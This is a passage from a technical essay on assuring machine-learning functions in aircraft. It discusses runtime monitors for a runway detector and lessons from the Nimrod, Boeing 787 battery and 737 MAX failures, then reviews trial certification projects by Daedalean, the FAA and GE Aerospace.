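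Those catch rates are invented, and a rate measured for one network or airport may not hold for another. A more basic problem is that a network may locate a runway correctly in an unfamiliar image and fail on a familiar one, so the runway-monitoring study treats unfamiliarity as only a rough proxy for error. A familiar image can also fall outside the conditions in which the network is permitted to operate. Only 7,868 of the 12,212 images in the original training set (64%) were inside the approach cone, and the researchers removed the rest before training.

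A network's own estimate of its uncertainty does not solve this problem. Klushyn and colleagues learn such estimates from errors on the training data, and *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* warns that a network may report high confidence in a severe error when the image is unfamiliar. The latter paper therefore adds a geometric check borrowed from satellite navigation. The four corners of a runway give eight image coordinates, two more than the six unknowns in the aircraft's position and attitude. Software finds the position and attitude that best fit the corners and raises an alarm if the remaining mismatch is too large.

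The researchers simulated a mistake in which the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. The mismatch clearly separated these cases from normal ones. The check weakens when the corner errors are correlated, and it cannot detect perfectly correlated errors. If all four corners shift to match the view from another position, the geometry is consistent but the position is wrong. The trial used still images, and the clear separation applies to one kind of large, artificial error, so the trial does not provide a general miss rate.

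### The FAA's three questions

In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA lists runtime assurance as a research topic and asks three questions about it. An applicant would have to justify the approach on these points, but the questions do not rule it out.

#### Is the monitor's model right?

The detector's monitor contains no learned parts, so developers can trace its requirements to code, test it under DO-178C and prove some of its properties. They can also feed it false runway positions as often as they like. Three million such trials without a miss would support the claim that the monitor misses fewer than one in a million errors of the kinds they inserted. This is an advantage over testing the network, whose dangerous errors are rare and hard to predict.

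Those trials do not show whether the monitor's rules describe the world correctly. Developers can verify the comparison with the surveyed threshold perfectly even if the survey is outdated. They can also insert only the errors they think of, so the trials may miss the conditions that make the network and the monitor fail together.

#### Why is the backup not the primary system?

A go-around keeps the aircraft safe but does not land it. Nagarajan and colleagues accept a backup with lower performance, provided it is safe throughout the complex function's operation. This answers the FAA's question for the go-around function, but not for the satellite position used by the monitor. If that position is accurate and dependable enough to catch nearly every ten-metre error, the maker has to explain why the autopilot doesn't follow it to the runway.

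One answer is that checking is less demanding than guiding. Landing guidance has to be precise and continuous down to the runway, whereas a monitor only needs to recognise a large error and can command a go-around whenever its satellite signal is too poor. This answer fails if the maker sells the detector for airports where satellite signals are jammed or blocked, because the monitor would be unavailable where the detector was most useful. That product would need another independent source of position.

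#### How much confidence does the backup deserve?

Conventional autopilots already fly go-arounds, so the maker can draw on established methods and service experience. But it must still show that the manoeuvre works from every position and speed at which the monitor might select it, including after the network has steered the aircraft off course. A service record of mostly routine go-arounds may contain few such cases.

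Because the backup could also fail unnoticed, ASTM requires designers to detect and handle failures of the monitor, switch and backup. Mathematical guarantees can support the case, but only where their assumptions hold. The method of Singletary and colleagues requires a model of the aircraft's motion and a backup manoeuvre that is already safe from some starting conditions. None of this gives a single confidence figure, so the applicant and the regulator would have to agree on how much evidence is enough.

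### Functions without a safe backup

The approach works best when stopping the task leaves the aircraft safe. An aircraft at 300 feet with enough fuel and clear terrain ahead can abandon its landing. It may have no safe alternative in the last few seconds of a landing in fog, when it has too little fuel for another approach, or when it is gliding without engine power. Similarly, it may be unable to abandon a take-off safely once it is moving too fast to stop on the runway. When a collision-avoidance system must choose a turn seconds before impact, no other protection remains.

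Some backups are suitable only for aircraft with no one on board, so an airliner cannot use them. Nagarajan and colleagues describe one from a German project on uncrewed cargo aircraft, in which the system ends the flight if the aircraft crosses a boundary, to keep it away from populated areas.

The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) calls automation autonomous when the pilot has no means of performing the task. Such automation must respond appropriately in all possible operating conditions because the pilot cannot step in. Where a pilot can take over, the maker has to show that the pilot will do so in time, an assumption that proved wrong in the 737 MAX crashes.

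### The assurance level of each part

Nagarajan and colleagues say that the parts that limit a complex function need the same assurance level as the function they protect. For landing in fog, the input manager, monitor, switch and go-around function would therefore all need DAL A. The maker would also have to justify the satellite data and runway survey to a matching standard, because an error in either could disable the monitor.

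The network could then have a lower assurance level, if the safety assessment accepts that the monitor is independent. A reduction to DAL C would bring it within the limit of the draft ARP6983/ED-324 standard, but EASA would want a better reason for the reduction than the small size of the learned part. The network would still need some assurance, because the calculation for fog relied on a dangerous error rate of one in 1,000 landings. Supporting that figure takes about 3,000 representative approaches without a dangerous error.

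ASTM lists easier upgrades as a benefit, since the maker can change the complex function while the trusted parts stay the same. This benefit is more limited for the detector, because a retrained network may make fewer mistakes overall but more in the valleys, where the monitor is weakest. The maker would need to reassess how the network and monitor fail together before relying on the old calculation.

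## What accidents show about justifications that failed

The runway detector's safety argument depends on assumptions that its maker cannot fully test before approval, for example that pilots will notice an offset, or that the monitor and the network will not fail together. When a design fails, accident investigators can sometimes check such assumptions by comparing what happened with the documents in which the company and its regulator justified the design. They did so in unusual detail after a British patrol aircraft exploded in 2006, after the Boeing 787's batteries failed in 2013, and after the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019.

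### The Nimrod's safety case

On 2 September 2006, the Royal Air Force's Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, then exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the independent inquiry, which published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The likely cause was fuel leaking onto a pipe at about 400 degrees, in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. FlightGlobal reported that an earlier RAF board of inquiry could not examine the wreckage because of Taliban activity in the area, so this explanation rests on recordings, photographs and the aircraft's design.

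The Nimrod already had a safety case. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had spent four years on it and charged several hundred thousand pounds. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) described it as a large quantity of paper claiming that the aircraft was safe. The engineers and aircrew at the Nimrod's home base had no part in writing it, and few knew it existed. The people responsible signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation.

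BAE Systems had listed the hazard that probably destroyed RAF Nimrod XV230 but had not dealt with it. According to the review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the company left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", including this one. The official who had led the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team later told the inquest that the analysis had graded an explosion in the compartment concerned as "improbable". According to Army Technology, he thought a higher grade would have been right and would have led to further action. The error was therefore in moving from identifying the hazard to calling its risk acceptable.

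People accepted that step because they already believed the conclusion. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes Haddon-Cave blaming a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. A rough calculation illustrates how little such a record proves. Forty aircraft each flying 300 hours a year for 30 years (invented figures) would accumulate 360,000 hours. Even with no fires, that would support only the claim that fires occur less than once in 120,000 hours.

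The Nimrod's record was also less reassuring than it sounded, because the aircraft had leaked fuel repeatedly in the 1970s and 1980s and people had come to regard the leaks as normal. By 2006 the aircraft were older and the RAF was flying them harder, over Kosovo, Iraq and Afghanistan. Haddon-Cave found that safety cases for old military aircraft generally described the aircraft as originally designed and ignored wear.

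The defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* reports that the review concluded that neither the ministry nor QinetiQ had asked intelligent questions, and that the ministry had "outsourced its thinking".

### The Boeing 787's batteries

Boeing told the FAA in 2004 that it intended to use lithium-ion batteries in the 787, which was then expected to be the first airliner to have them permanently installed. The FAA's battery rules did not cover them adequately, so in 2007 it issued special conditions with nine requirements. The FAA had foreseen the hazard that engineers call thermal runaway, and one requirement was that the design preclude "self-sustaining, uncontrolled increases in temperature or pressure".

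Boeing, its French contractor Thales and the Japanese battery maker GS Yuasa then had to show that the batteries complied. Boeing classed venting of smoke without fire as hazardous and venting with fire as catastrophic. According to the safety assessment, a cell would vent about once in 10 million flight hours, and overcharging was the only known way to cause a fire. Boeing designed protections intended to make that a one-in-a-billion event.

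On 7 January 2013, a mechanic found a battery burning in a Japan Airlines 787 parked at Boston. Nine days later, an All Nippon Airways 787 made an emergency landing in Japan after its main battery, the same model as the one in Boston, vented. The entire 787 fleet had flown less than 52,000 hours, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the Boston fire, *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014).

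The predicted rate implied 0.005 ventings in 52,000 hours. Two occurred, or about one in 26,000 hours, which is 385 times the predicted rate. Two events are a small sample, but we can still be 95% confident that the true rate was at least one in 146,000 hours, or 68 times the prediction. Each aircraft had two such batteries, so if the prediction was for a single battery, both ratios would be half as large.

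#### Borrowed failure data

The prediction was based on about 14,000 industrial cells that GS Yuasa had already sold, none of which had failed. This sample may well have been large enough. For an eight-cell battery to vent no more than once in 10 million hours, each cell must vent no more than once in 80 million hours. Supporting that limit with a failure-free record takes 240 million cell-hours, which 14,000 cells accumulate in about two years.

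The weak point was the assumption that cells in an aircraft would behave like cells in industrial equipment. The NTSB considered the statistical method consistent with industry practice, provided that cells in both settings faced similar stresses. GS Yuasa had concluded that they did, but investigators found no document comparing the two uses or environments. For example, only the aircraft's cells experience changes in altitude.

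Tests after the fire suggested that the difference mattered. One of the 787's batteries starts the auxiliary power unit, a small engine in the tail, and this draws a very large current. When investigators simulated repeated starts, a riveted joint in one cell reached 157°C, hot enough to melt the separator between the electrodes. The battery's temperature sensors did not detect this heat. Boeing had also set the maximum operating temperature at 70°C, the same as for the older nickel-cadmium batteries in its other aircraft, but these lithium-ion cells began to heat themselves at 62°C.

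The runway detector's record on drones would have the same weakness as evidence for an airliner.

#### One test of whether the failure spreads

Boeing knew that a short circuit inside a cell could make it overheat and vent, but assumed that the other seven cells would be unaffected. It relied mainly on a test in November 2006, in which GS Yuasa drove a nail through one cell of a preproduction battery. The cell smoked, but its neighbours did not vent. After the 2013 failures, American and Japanese investigators repeated the test under other conditions.

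| Test | Approximate temperature | Battery case electrically grounded, as in the aircraft? | Did the failure spread to other cells? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS Yuasa, 2006 | 10–15°C | No | No |
| Japanese investigators | 30°C | No | No |
| Japanese investigators | 30°C | Yes | Yes |
| Japanese investigators | 70°C | Yes | Yes |
| US investigators | 70°C | No | Yes |

The original test was run at mild temperatures with an ungrounded case, and the failure did not spread. Each result in the table comes from a single battery, so the results are too few to establish exactly how much each factor contributed, but they are enough to refute the general claim.

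There had been earlier warnings. In the same month as the nail test, a 787 development battery caught fire while technicians were charging it. The suspected cause was a short circuit in one cell, followed by overcharging of at least one other. In 2009 another battery vented electrolyte during a test of the whole electrical system. The failure stayed in one cell, and at a hearing in 2013 a Boeing representative cited it among the evidence that failures do not spread. The NTSB rejected that inference because the 2009 test was not designed to examine whether failures spread.

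Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA and the agency's own engineers both reviewed the safety assessment, and neither group noticed the gap. The assessment assumed that a failure would stay in one cell but did not list this as an assumption, so it was easy to miss. None of the documents that Boeing and the FAA had agreed on linked each special condition to the relevant hazards, battery requirements and test results. With those links, reviewers would probably have seen that no test showed compliance with the condition on thermal runaway.

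Boeing redesigned the battery to make such failures rarer and less likely to spread. It also put the battery in a sealed steel enclosure with a duct that carries smoke out of the aircraft, so the justification no longer depended on the cells almost never failing. The change proved useful a year later, when smoke appeared under a Japan Airlines 787 parked at Tokyo's Narita airport (Japan Civil Aviation Bureau, *Assessment Report*, 2014). One cell had vented, but the other seven had not.

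### The Boeing 737 MAX's flight-control function

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack (the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air). To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moves the horizontal tail to push the nose down. A sensor on the side of the fuselage measures the angle of attack.

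On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea near Jakarta, killing 189 people. Its left sensor was reading about 21 degrees too high, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa after another false reading, killing 157.

#### From pilot response to a single sensor

Boeing's safety assessment classed an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as a major failure condition. Boeing assumed pilots would recognise the movement of the tail, counter it within seconds using the trim switches on the control column, and if necessary switch off the motor that moves the tail.

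Boeing had tested this in a simulator, but it had simulated only the movement of the tail. In a September 2019 report, the NTSB pointed out that a false angle-of-attack reading also causes other effects. The same broken sensor gave the Lion Air crew a stall warning that shook the control column, as well as conflicting speed and altitude readings.

A US House of Representatives committee investigation found that Boeing had contrary evidence. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and considered the result catastrophic.

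The assumption about pilots determined the hazard classification, which determined how much protection the function needed. One sensor was acceptable for a failure condition classed as major, but if Boeing had classed it as catastrophic, the rule against single failures would have prohibited relying on one sensor. Indonesia's accident investigators noted that the classification also exempted MCAS from a more rigorous analysis of its failure modes and fault combinations.

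The major class permits a failure rate on the order of one per 100,000 flight hours. A fleet of 400 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, could then have about twelve unwanted activations a year and still comply. Almost all of the protection therefore came from the pilots, since the fleet would lose about one aircraft a year if crews failed to recover from one in ten activations.

Crews sometimes coped with the fault. On the day before the Lion Air crash, another crew met it on the same aircraft, switched off the tail motor and landed safely, though a third pilot happened to be in the cockpit. The Ethiopian crew also switched off the motor, as Boeing had advised after the first crash, but could not restore the trim by hand and switched the motor back on. The US and French investigation agencies thought that Ethiopia's final report gave too little attention to the crew's handling of the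 aircraft, including its high speed. Their criticism bears on how to divide responsibility for the crash, but it does not justify the safety assessment, which had assumed that crews would cope.

#### The change made in 2016

The early MCAS operated only at high speed, activated only when both the angle of attack and the acceleration were high, and could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. After flight tests in 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds, removed the acceleration condition and allowed it to move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees. It could also activate again after a pilot had countered it.

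Boeing should have reassessed the hazard when it quadrupled MCAS's authority and removed a safeguard, but it kept the original hazard classification. The Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2020 that the company had not sent certification documents detailing the change to the FAA. The agency's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the people who decided what training pilots needed said they did not. An international panel of regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, found in 2019 that the documents given to the FAA never presented MCAS as one complete function that someone could evaluate.

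In December 2015, a Boeing engineer asked in an email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single angle-of-attack sensor. In assurance-case terms, the question was a defeater, but no process required anyone to resolve it before certification could continue.

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the MAX fleet might have as many as 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime. It let the aircraft keep flying and relied on pilots to follow the published procedure while Boeing worked on new software. The second crash came a little over four months after the first. When the FAA lifted the resulting grounding in November 2020, the revised MCAS compared two sensors, stayed off if they disagreed, activated only once for each high-angle event, and could no longer overpower a pilot pulling on the column.

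### Changes in US law and FAA practice

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA. This includes the design and failure modes of any system that changes an airliner's flight path without a command from the crew. Manufacturers must also report later changes to this information. These requirements directly address the way the stronger MCAS escaped attention.

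The law also bars the FAA from delegating findings about critical design features to a manufacturer's employees until the agency has reviewed and validated the underlying assumptions about human behaviour. Companies may not interfere with employees who do certification work on the FAA's behalf. The Act also required the FAA to make manufacturers run safety management systems (organised procedures for finding and controlling risks), and the agency issued that rule in 2024.

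Another provision would have stopped the FAA from certifying airliners without a modern crew-alerting system after December 2022. That would have blocked the MAX-7 and MAX-10, the smallest and largest versions of the MAX, which were still awaiting approval. Congress exempted them shortly before the deadline, on condition that Boeing improve their angle-of-attack information and let crews silence false stall and overspeed warnings.

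The FAA (2026) announced on 3 August 2026 that it had certified the MAX-7 after "almost a decade of extensive review". It said its staff had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, system safety assessments, human factors and crew alerting. Before approval, the agency required changes to the flight-control software and alerting system, and a redesigned engine anti-ice system. The old anti-ice system could overheat the engine inlet and weaken the structure around it. MAX versions already in service had the same weakness, which was discovered only after they were certified.

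The announcement is evidence of closer involvement by the regulator. It is weaker evidence that the review was effective, because it comes from the reviewer and omits the assumptions the FAA checked and the results. A review can also take a long time for reasons unrelated to its depth, such as waiting for a redesign. The FAA is also keeping inspectors at Boeing's factories. Even a sound design review does not protect against faulty assembly, which caused a panel to blow out of a MAX-9 in flight in January 2024.

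The new law is less relevant to the 787's batteries, where the main problem was unsuitable evidence, because guidance on that already existed. Boeing said it had followed a draft FAA circular from 2002, which asked applicants to identify and justify their data and assumptions, and to be more conservative where they could not. The NTSB found that the battery analysis did not appear consistent with the draft. It recommended training FAA engineers on this point and having panels of independent experts advise on new technology early in a project. The FAA issued the final circular in 2024.

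### Leveson's criticism of safety cases

Nancy Leveson made the best-known argument against safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe will, through confirmation bias, look for evidence that it is and give too little weight to evidence that it is not. They can nearly always find favourable evidence, since even a dangerous system works most of the time. She therefore wanted analysts to try to show that the system is unsafe, and to start early enough to influence the design.

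Haddon-Cave made much the same complaint about military safety cases, which he called "self-fulfilling prophesies". He found that consultants wrote many of them to a standard format and made them long to justify the invoice, and that secretaries wrote some. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes the result as a "paperwork culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but do little to make it safe.

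Leveson also claimed that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had "experienced much higher accident rates". Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, calls this a "bold statement" and says it drew much of the attention the paper received. The comparison only weakly supports her view, because drilling for oil at sea is dangerous under any regulator, and governments may have introduced safety cases there because of earlier disasters. A fair test would compare similar platforms with and without safety cases.

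Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some of the criticisms as resting on false premises, such as the idea that developers write safety cases only at the end of a project. They accept that the risk of confirmation bias is credible, but reply that one could ask the same questions of every safety activity.

#### Whether the bias needs a safety case

The 787 and 737 MAX support that reply. FAA rules do not call for a formal safety case, and Boeing used the ordinary safety assessment process for both aircraft. Yet its engineers treated a single nail test as conclusive, and they kept relying on pilots to react quickly even after a test pilot had failed to. A contributor to a 2014 mailing-list discussion, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, reports that some companies present the same material for the same equipment in both kinds of proceeding. The contributor sees no systematic bias in how assessors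 work under either. That is one person's experience, but it fits these two cases.

The two Boeing failures show that abolishing safety cases would not eliminate the bias. They do not show that safety cases are free of it, because American airliners do not have safety cases. Leveson's argument applies to any justification that an applicant compiles to obtain approval, including an ordinary FAA safety assessment.

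#### Independent challenge

If authors favour their own conclusion, a natural remedy is to have somebody else challenge it. All three projects nominally had independent reviewers. QinetiQ did not ask the necessary questions about the Nimrod. The 787's reviewers could not check an assumption that nobody had written down, and some of the MAX's reviewers had an outdated description of the function.

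Independence therefore did little good without knowledge, information and a reason to look for trouble. Haddon-Cave repeats the safety researcher Tim Kelly's warning that projects often have people who can write a safety case but nobody with the skill to challenge it. A former railway inspector made a related complaint at Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, years before the Nimrod fire: auditors chased paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

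Published objections to assurance cases also include their reliance on a country's regulatory culture and a lack of guidance on building good arguments, according to *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018).

#### Recording and resolving doubts

A more specific remedy is to record defeaters. In each of the three cases, a relevant doubt had surfaced before the accident. The Nimrod's hazard list included the risk of the fire that eventually occurred, a 787 battery had burned during development, and a Boeing engineer had asked about the single sensor. The main problem was that work could continue when these doubts had been answered poorly or not at all.

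A rule that an open defeater blocks approval would have stopped the Nimrod's safety case, in which 40% of the hazards were still open, if anyone had enforced it. The rule would have helped less with the MAX, because Boeing could have answered the engineer's question with its official position that the pilot would intervene. Somebody would then have had to challenge that answer with a realistic simulator trial.

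Haddon-Cave also wanted to change the claim. He still considers safety cases "invaluable tools" and recommended that the ministry keep them, but rename them "risk cases" to remind authors to manage risk rather than assume safety. He wanted them short, easy to read, and written in-house with the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. Two York researchers, Kelly and John McDermid, similarly proposed that authors argue that "the risks are controlled", since no system is absolutely safe. Both proposals are sensible, but a careless author can assume that risks are controlled just as easily as they can assume that a system is safe. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) still lists confirmation bias first among the problems that Leveson and Haddon-Cave identified.

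### Justifications that nobody investigates

Accident reports are a poor basis for estimating how often bad justifications lead to accidents, because they leave out systems that had the same flaws but did not fail. Suppose a regulator has approved 200 systems, three of them later fail, and investigators find an untested assumption in all three justifications. The accident reports would be the same whether ten or 190 of the 200 justifications contained such an assumption. If ten did, 30% of those systems failed, and the regulator should be alarmed by the next untested assumption it sees. If 190 did, fewer than 2% of those systems failed, and an untested assumption does little to distinguish dangerous systems from safe ones.

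Nobody knows which situation is closer to the truth, because investigators don't examine justifications that worked. The fallacies that Greenwell, Holloway and Knight found in three industrial safety cases suggest that flawed arguments are common, but that sample is also tiny. Investigators also benefit from hindsight, because after a battery has burned they can easily pick out the missing test at 70°C from hundreds of other tests that nobody performed.

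A better comparison would randomly sample approved systems, some with accidents and some without, and ask reviewers who did not know the outcomes to judge each system's safety justification. If the reviewers could not tell the two groups apart, accident reports would be a poor guide to what regulators should demand. Such a study would need many systems, because serious failures are rare, and companies would have to show outsiders their confidential safety assessments.

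After the 787's battery failures, a joint FAA and Boeing team reviewed the design, manufacture and assembly of the whole aircraft. In March 2014 it reported that the 787 was soundly designed and met its intended safety level, and that both organisations had effective processes for correcting problems. Eight months later, the NTSB attributed the battery fire in Boston partly to a design deficiency that Boeing had failed to prevent and the FAA had failed to notice. Both conclusions could be right, since the team assessed the whole aircraft and the NTSB a single battery, but the team was judging the work of its own members' employers.

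## What trial projects with learned systems have shown

Several companies, some working with regulators, have tried to assemble the whole safety justification for a learned airborne function without putting the function into service. No lives depend on the justification in these trial projects, so they are a safe way to find out which parts of the argument fail. But the engineers who write the reports often work for the company whose product or method is being evaluated, so the details of what they tested are more informative than their overall conclusions.

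### Daedalean's projects with the European regulator

Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops autonomous flight-control software, carried out two research contracts with EASA. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes the first, which ran from July 2019 to March 2020 and examined the obstacles to using neural networks in safety-critical aircraft functions. Its main example was a camera system that finds a runway and guides a small aircraft towards it, much like the invented runway detector. The project produced the W-shaped process and an outline of how a safety assessment could account for a network's errors.

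The second contract lasted ten months and ended in May 2021 with a 136-page report. According to AVweb's *Daedalean and EASA Conclude Second Project* (2021), the project covered topics that the first had left out and developed learning assurance further. Its example was a system that detects other aircraft in camera images.

EASA uses such contracts to learn about a technology early, and neither contract was an application for approval. In April 2021 EASA followed them with guidance, the 143-page first issue of its concept paper, which used Daedalean's landing system as an example. The SAE and EUROCAE committee later built the W-shaped process into its draft standard. Regulators and engineers evidently found the process sensible, but someone still had to try it on a real product, and Daedalean did so with the FAA.

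### The FAA's flights with Daedalean's landing system

From September 2020 to September 2021, Daedalean and the FAA applied the W-shaped process to the landing system and tested the system in flight. The FAA wanted to know whether the process could satisfy the intent of the agency's certification methods, and whether the system could help private pilots land when satellite navigation fails. Daedalean designed the system for hard-surface runways by day in good visibility.

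The camera takes six images a second. One network finds the runway, and a conventional program tracks it from image to image and crops a small square around it. A second network then estimates six numbers that describe the runway's shape in the image, such as the point where its two sides appear to meet in the distance. Four copies of this network, each trained from different random starting weights, make separate estimates, and disagreement among them indicates uncertainty. Conventional software calculates the aircraft's position from the six numbers and smooths the result over time. The software also needs the runway's real width from a database, because a single camera cannot distinguish a wide runway far away from a narrow one nearby.

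In their safety assessment of the version that assists a pilot, Balduzzi and colleagues classed missing a runway, detecting a false one and losing guidance with a warning as minor failure conditions, because the pilot can see outside and land by eye. A minor failure condition normally calls for DAL D. The assessment also listed failure conditions for a fully autonomous version, but only as an example outside the project's scope.

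#### Requirements and data

The engineers wrote some requirements for the network as numbers. For instance, it had to identify runways between 0.3 and 2 nautical miles away in images whose brightness, sharpness and contrast were within stated limits. This only partly solves the problem that no formula describes what a runway looks like, because conventional software can check whether an image is within the limits, but not whether the network has identified the runway in it.

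The developers labelled more than 200,000 real images from 14 airports in Europe and the United States, and added over 30,000 synthetic ones. Labelling the real images at about 20 seconds each would have taken around 1,100 hours. The developers also set aside three groups of complete approaches and a group from runways that did not appear in training, to avoid checking the network only on near-copies of its training images.

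All of these were validation sets, which developers consult while they are still improving a network. The project had no test set, a serious omission by the engineers' own account of what the W requires. Balduzzi and colleagues compared the W with DO-178C table by table and found that configuration management and quality assurance carry over almost unchanged. Where DO-178C calls for tests of the finished program, they call for a third, independent set of images, which engineers run through the trained network and then through the version on the aircraft's computer. The project left this out because the system was still in design and the work would have taken too much time and money. The engineers acknowledge that theirs was "not a full certification exercise".

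#### The flight tests

On 31 March 2021, a Cessna 182 with a camera under its right wing made two flights in Florida while FAA staff observed. It flew eighteen approaches at two airports and landed at a third at the end of each flight.

| Runway | Approaches in the training data | Test approaches | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sebastian 10 | 25 | 4 | Good guidance, with brief losses during deliberately sharp turns |
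| Vero Beach 12L | None | 4 | Good guidance on two, none on the other two because a parallel runway came into view first |
| Vero Beach 12R | None | 3 | Good guidance despite sun glare, though distance and height were slightly too low on the first |
| Sebastian 23 | 2 | 7 | Guidance began later as the light faded, but always more than a nautical mile out |
| Melbourne 9L | 4 | 2 final landings | Good guidance by day, none in near darkness |

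A pilot in clear weather could have coped with all of these failures. When the parallel runway came into view first, the system's uncertainty estimate was very high and it gave no guidance, which is the right response if a pilot is flying. Between airports, it briefly tracked a river crossed by two bridges that looked like the ends of a runway. The errors in distance and height came from a slightly wrong runway width in the database, not from the network.

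The FAA pilots also reported that in the evening the system failed to detect a runway they could see. The camera had a fixed aperture and a limit on exposure, so its images were darker than the pilots' view. A pilot judging by eye might therefore think conditions were suitable for the system when they were not.

The flights are weak evidence of accuracy. The engineers compared the system's position estimates with GPS, which they assumed had an uncertainty of ten metres, so the same comparison could not have shown that the invented detector meets its ten-metre limit. They flew with the check for unfamiliar images switched off because it was unfinished. The system gave guidance down to touchdown, but they evaluated it only to 0.3 nautical miles (about 560 metres) from the runway. Even if none of the eighteen approaches included misleading guidance, that result would show with 95% confidence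 only that it occurs on fewer than about 15% of approaches.

The design has the same weakness as the invented detector's monitor when used as a backup for satellite navigation. One of the design's checks needs a rough position from another system, which could be satellite navigation itself.

### Two American reports from 2026

In 2026 the US transport library published two final reports on learned airborne systems. Both are studies, and neither amounts to an approval.

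The June report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, reviews a broad range of methods for verifying AI and limiting its risks, including runtime assurance and contingency management, which means planning what the aircraft will do when a function fails. Its abstract recommends new standards, as well as more research on real-time monitoring and on how people and AI work together. The abstract does not mention any system that a regulator accepted. The work ended in September 2024, so the recommendations were nearly two years old when they appeared.

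*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, July 2026) sets out one argument in detail, applying the Overarching Properties to a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft onto the runway's centre line after touchdown. The team, mostly from GE Aerospace, had already done this for a DAL D system, whose failure would have minor consequences, and wanted a harder case. The FAA sponsored the work, but the report carries a notice that it "does not constitute FAA policy".

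The team scored four candidates and chose runway alignment. The criteria with the highest weight included publishability, commercial interest to the FAA and an existing AI implementation, while the maturity of existing verification evidence had a weight of zero. This weighting is reasonable for trying out the structure of an argument. But the team only assumed DAL A for research, and nobody has shown that the system meets it.

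#### The runway-alignment system and its data

Three cameras, one on the nose and one on each wing, send images to three separate perception units. Each unit rejects unusual images, and a small neural network then estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle between its nose and the runway. The flight management system combines the three sets of estimates and sends steering commands to the autopilot. The system has two versions, and only one has a pilot who can override the autopilot.

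The network came from earlier research. Its creators had reduced each image to 8 by 16 grey pixels to keep the network simple enough for a mathematical verifier. They trained it on 179,327 images and tested it on 26,396. All the images came from a flight simulator and show one runway from a camera on the right wing of one aircraft. The tests therefore don't measure how the network performs at other airports, and the study has no data for the nose and left-wing cameras.

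The results do show the value of varied training data. The researchers measured error as a combined mean squared error for distance and angle. A network trained only on morning images had an error of 2.3 in the morning but 103 at night. The network trained on all conditions had an error between 2.7 and 3.7 by day and 15.7 at night, compared with 21.6 at night for a network trained only on night images. These averages do not measure how often the network would be wrong enough to steer the aircraft off the runway, which a DAL A safety assessment would need.

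#### The three arguments

For intent, Paul and colleagues say that the requirements must be correct, complete and verifiable, and that the training data must suit the foreseeable operating conditions. The input filter must also keep the network from processing images unlike those it was trained on. For correctness, developers must show that the network meets its requirements after training and again after installation on the flight computer or a suitable substitute. The people who do this final verification use data the developers have not seen.

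Innocuity is again the difficult property. To address it, the team lists every way the network and its filter could contribute to a hazard and requires a countermeasure for each, either within the unit or in the equipment that receives its output. The list includes ordinary wrong answers that could cause harm, even though engineers expect some wrong answers from any network. If the list is complete and every countermeasure works, no part of the network can have an unacceptable impact, whatever that part does.

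This argument avoids having to explain individual weights, but it depends on the list being complete. The team concedes in a footnote that completeness is hard to prove mathematically for systems of this kind in real environments. To use the argument, the maker of the runway detector would still have to persuade the regulator that its engineers had left nothing off the list.

The sample countermeasures also leave gaps. One requirement, meant to make the network robust, is that its training data include every known variation, other than deliberate attacks, that can affect the output. Developers could comply by adding foggy and tilted images, but this would not show that the network had learned to cope with them. Paul and colleagues treat the quality of this requirement as outside their scope. Other requirements call for the angle to the runway but set no limit on its error, and none of those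 listed covers the distance from the centre line.

To catch wrong answers, the flight management system must announce a failure if all three units disagree for ten consecutive cycles. If two units make the same mistake, which is plausible for networks trained on the same images, the system announces nothing because their answers agree. Even after announcing a failure, the system may be unable to steer if it can no longer tell where the runway is. The hazard assessment classes both loss of steering and wrong steering as catastrophic. A pilot could take over in one version, but the other has nobody to do so. The team offers the three-unit comparison only as a simple illustration, and a real design could add a different kind of sensor.

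The argument specifies what engineers must show but leaves them to decide how. Paul and colleagues list several questions they have not answered, including how to recognise an unusual image, how to assign a failure probability to a network, and how to test whether a data set represents complex operating conditions. Their outline of a DAL A argument is plausible, but most of the evidence is still missing.

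### The record of approved functions

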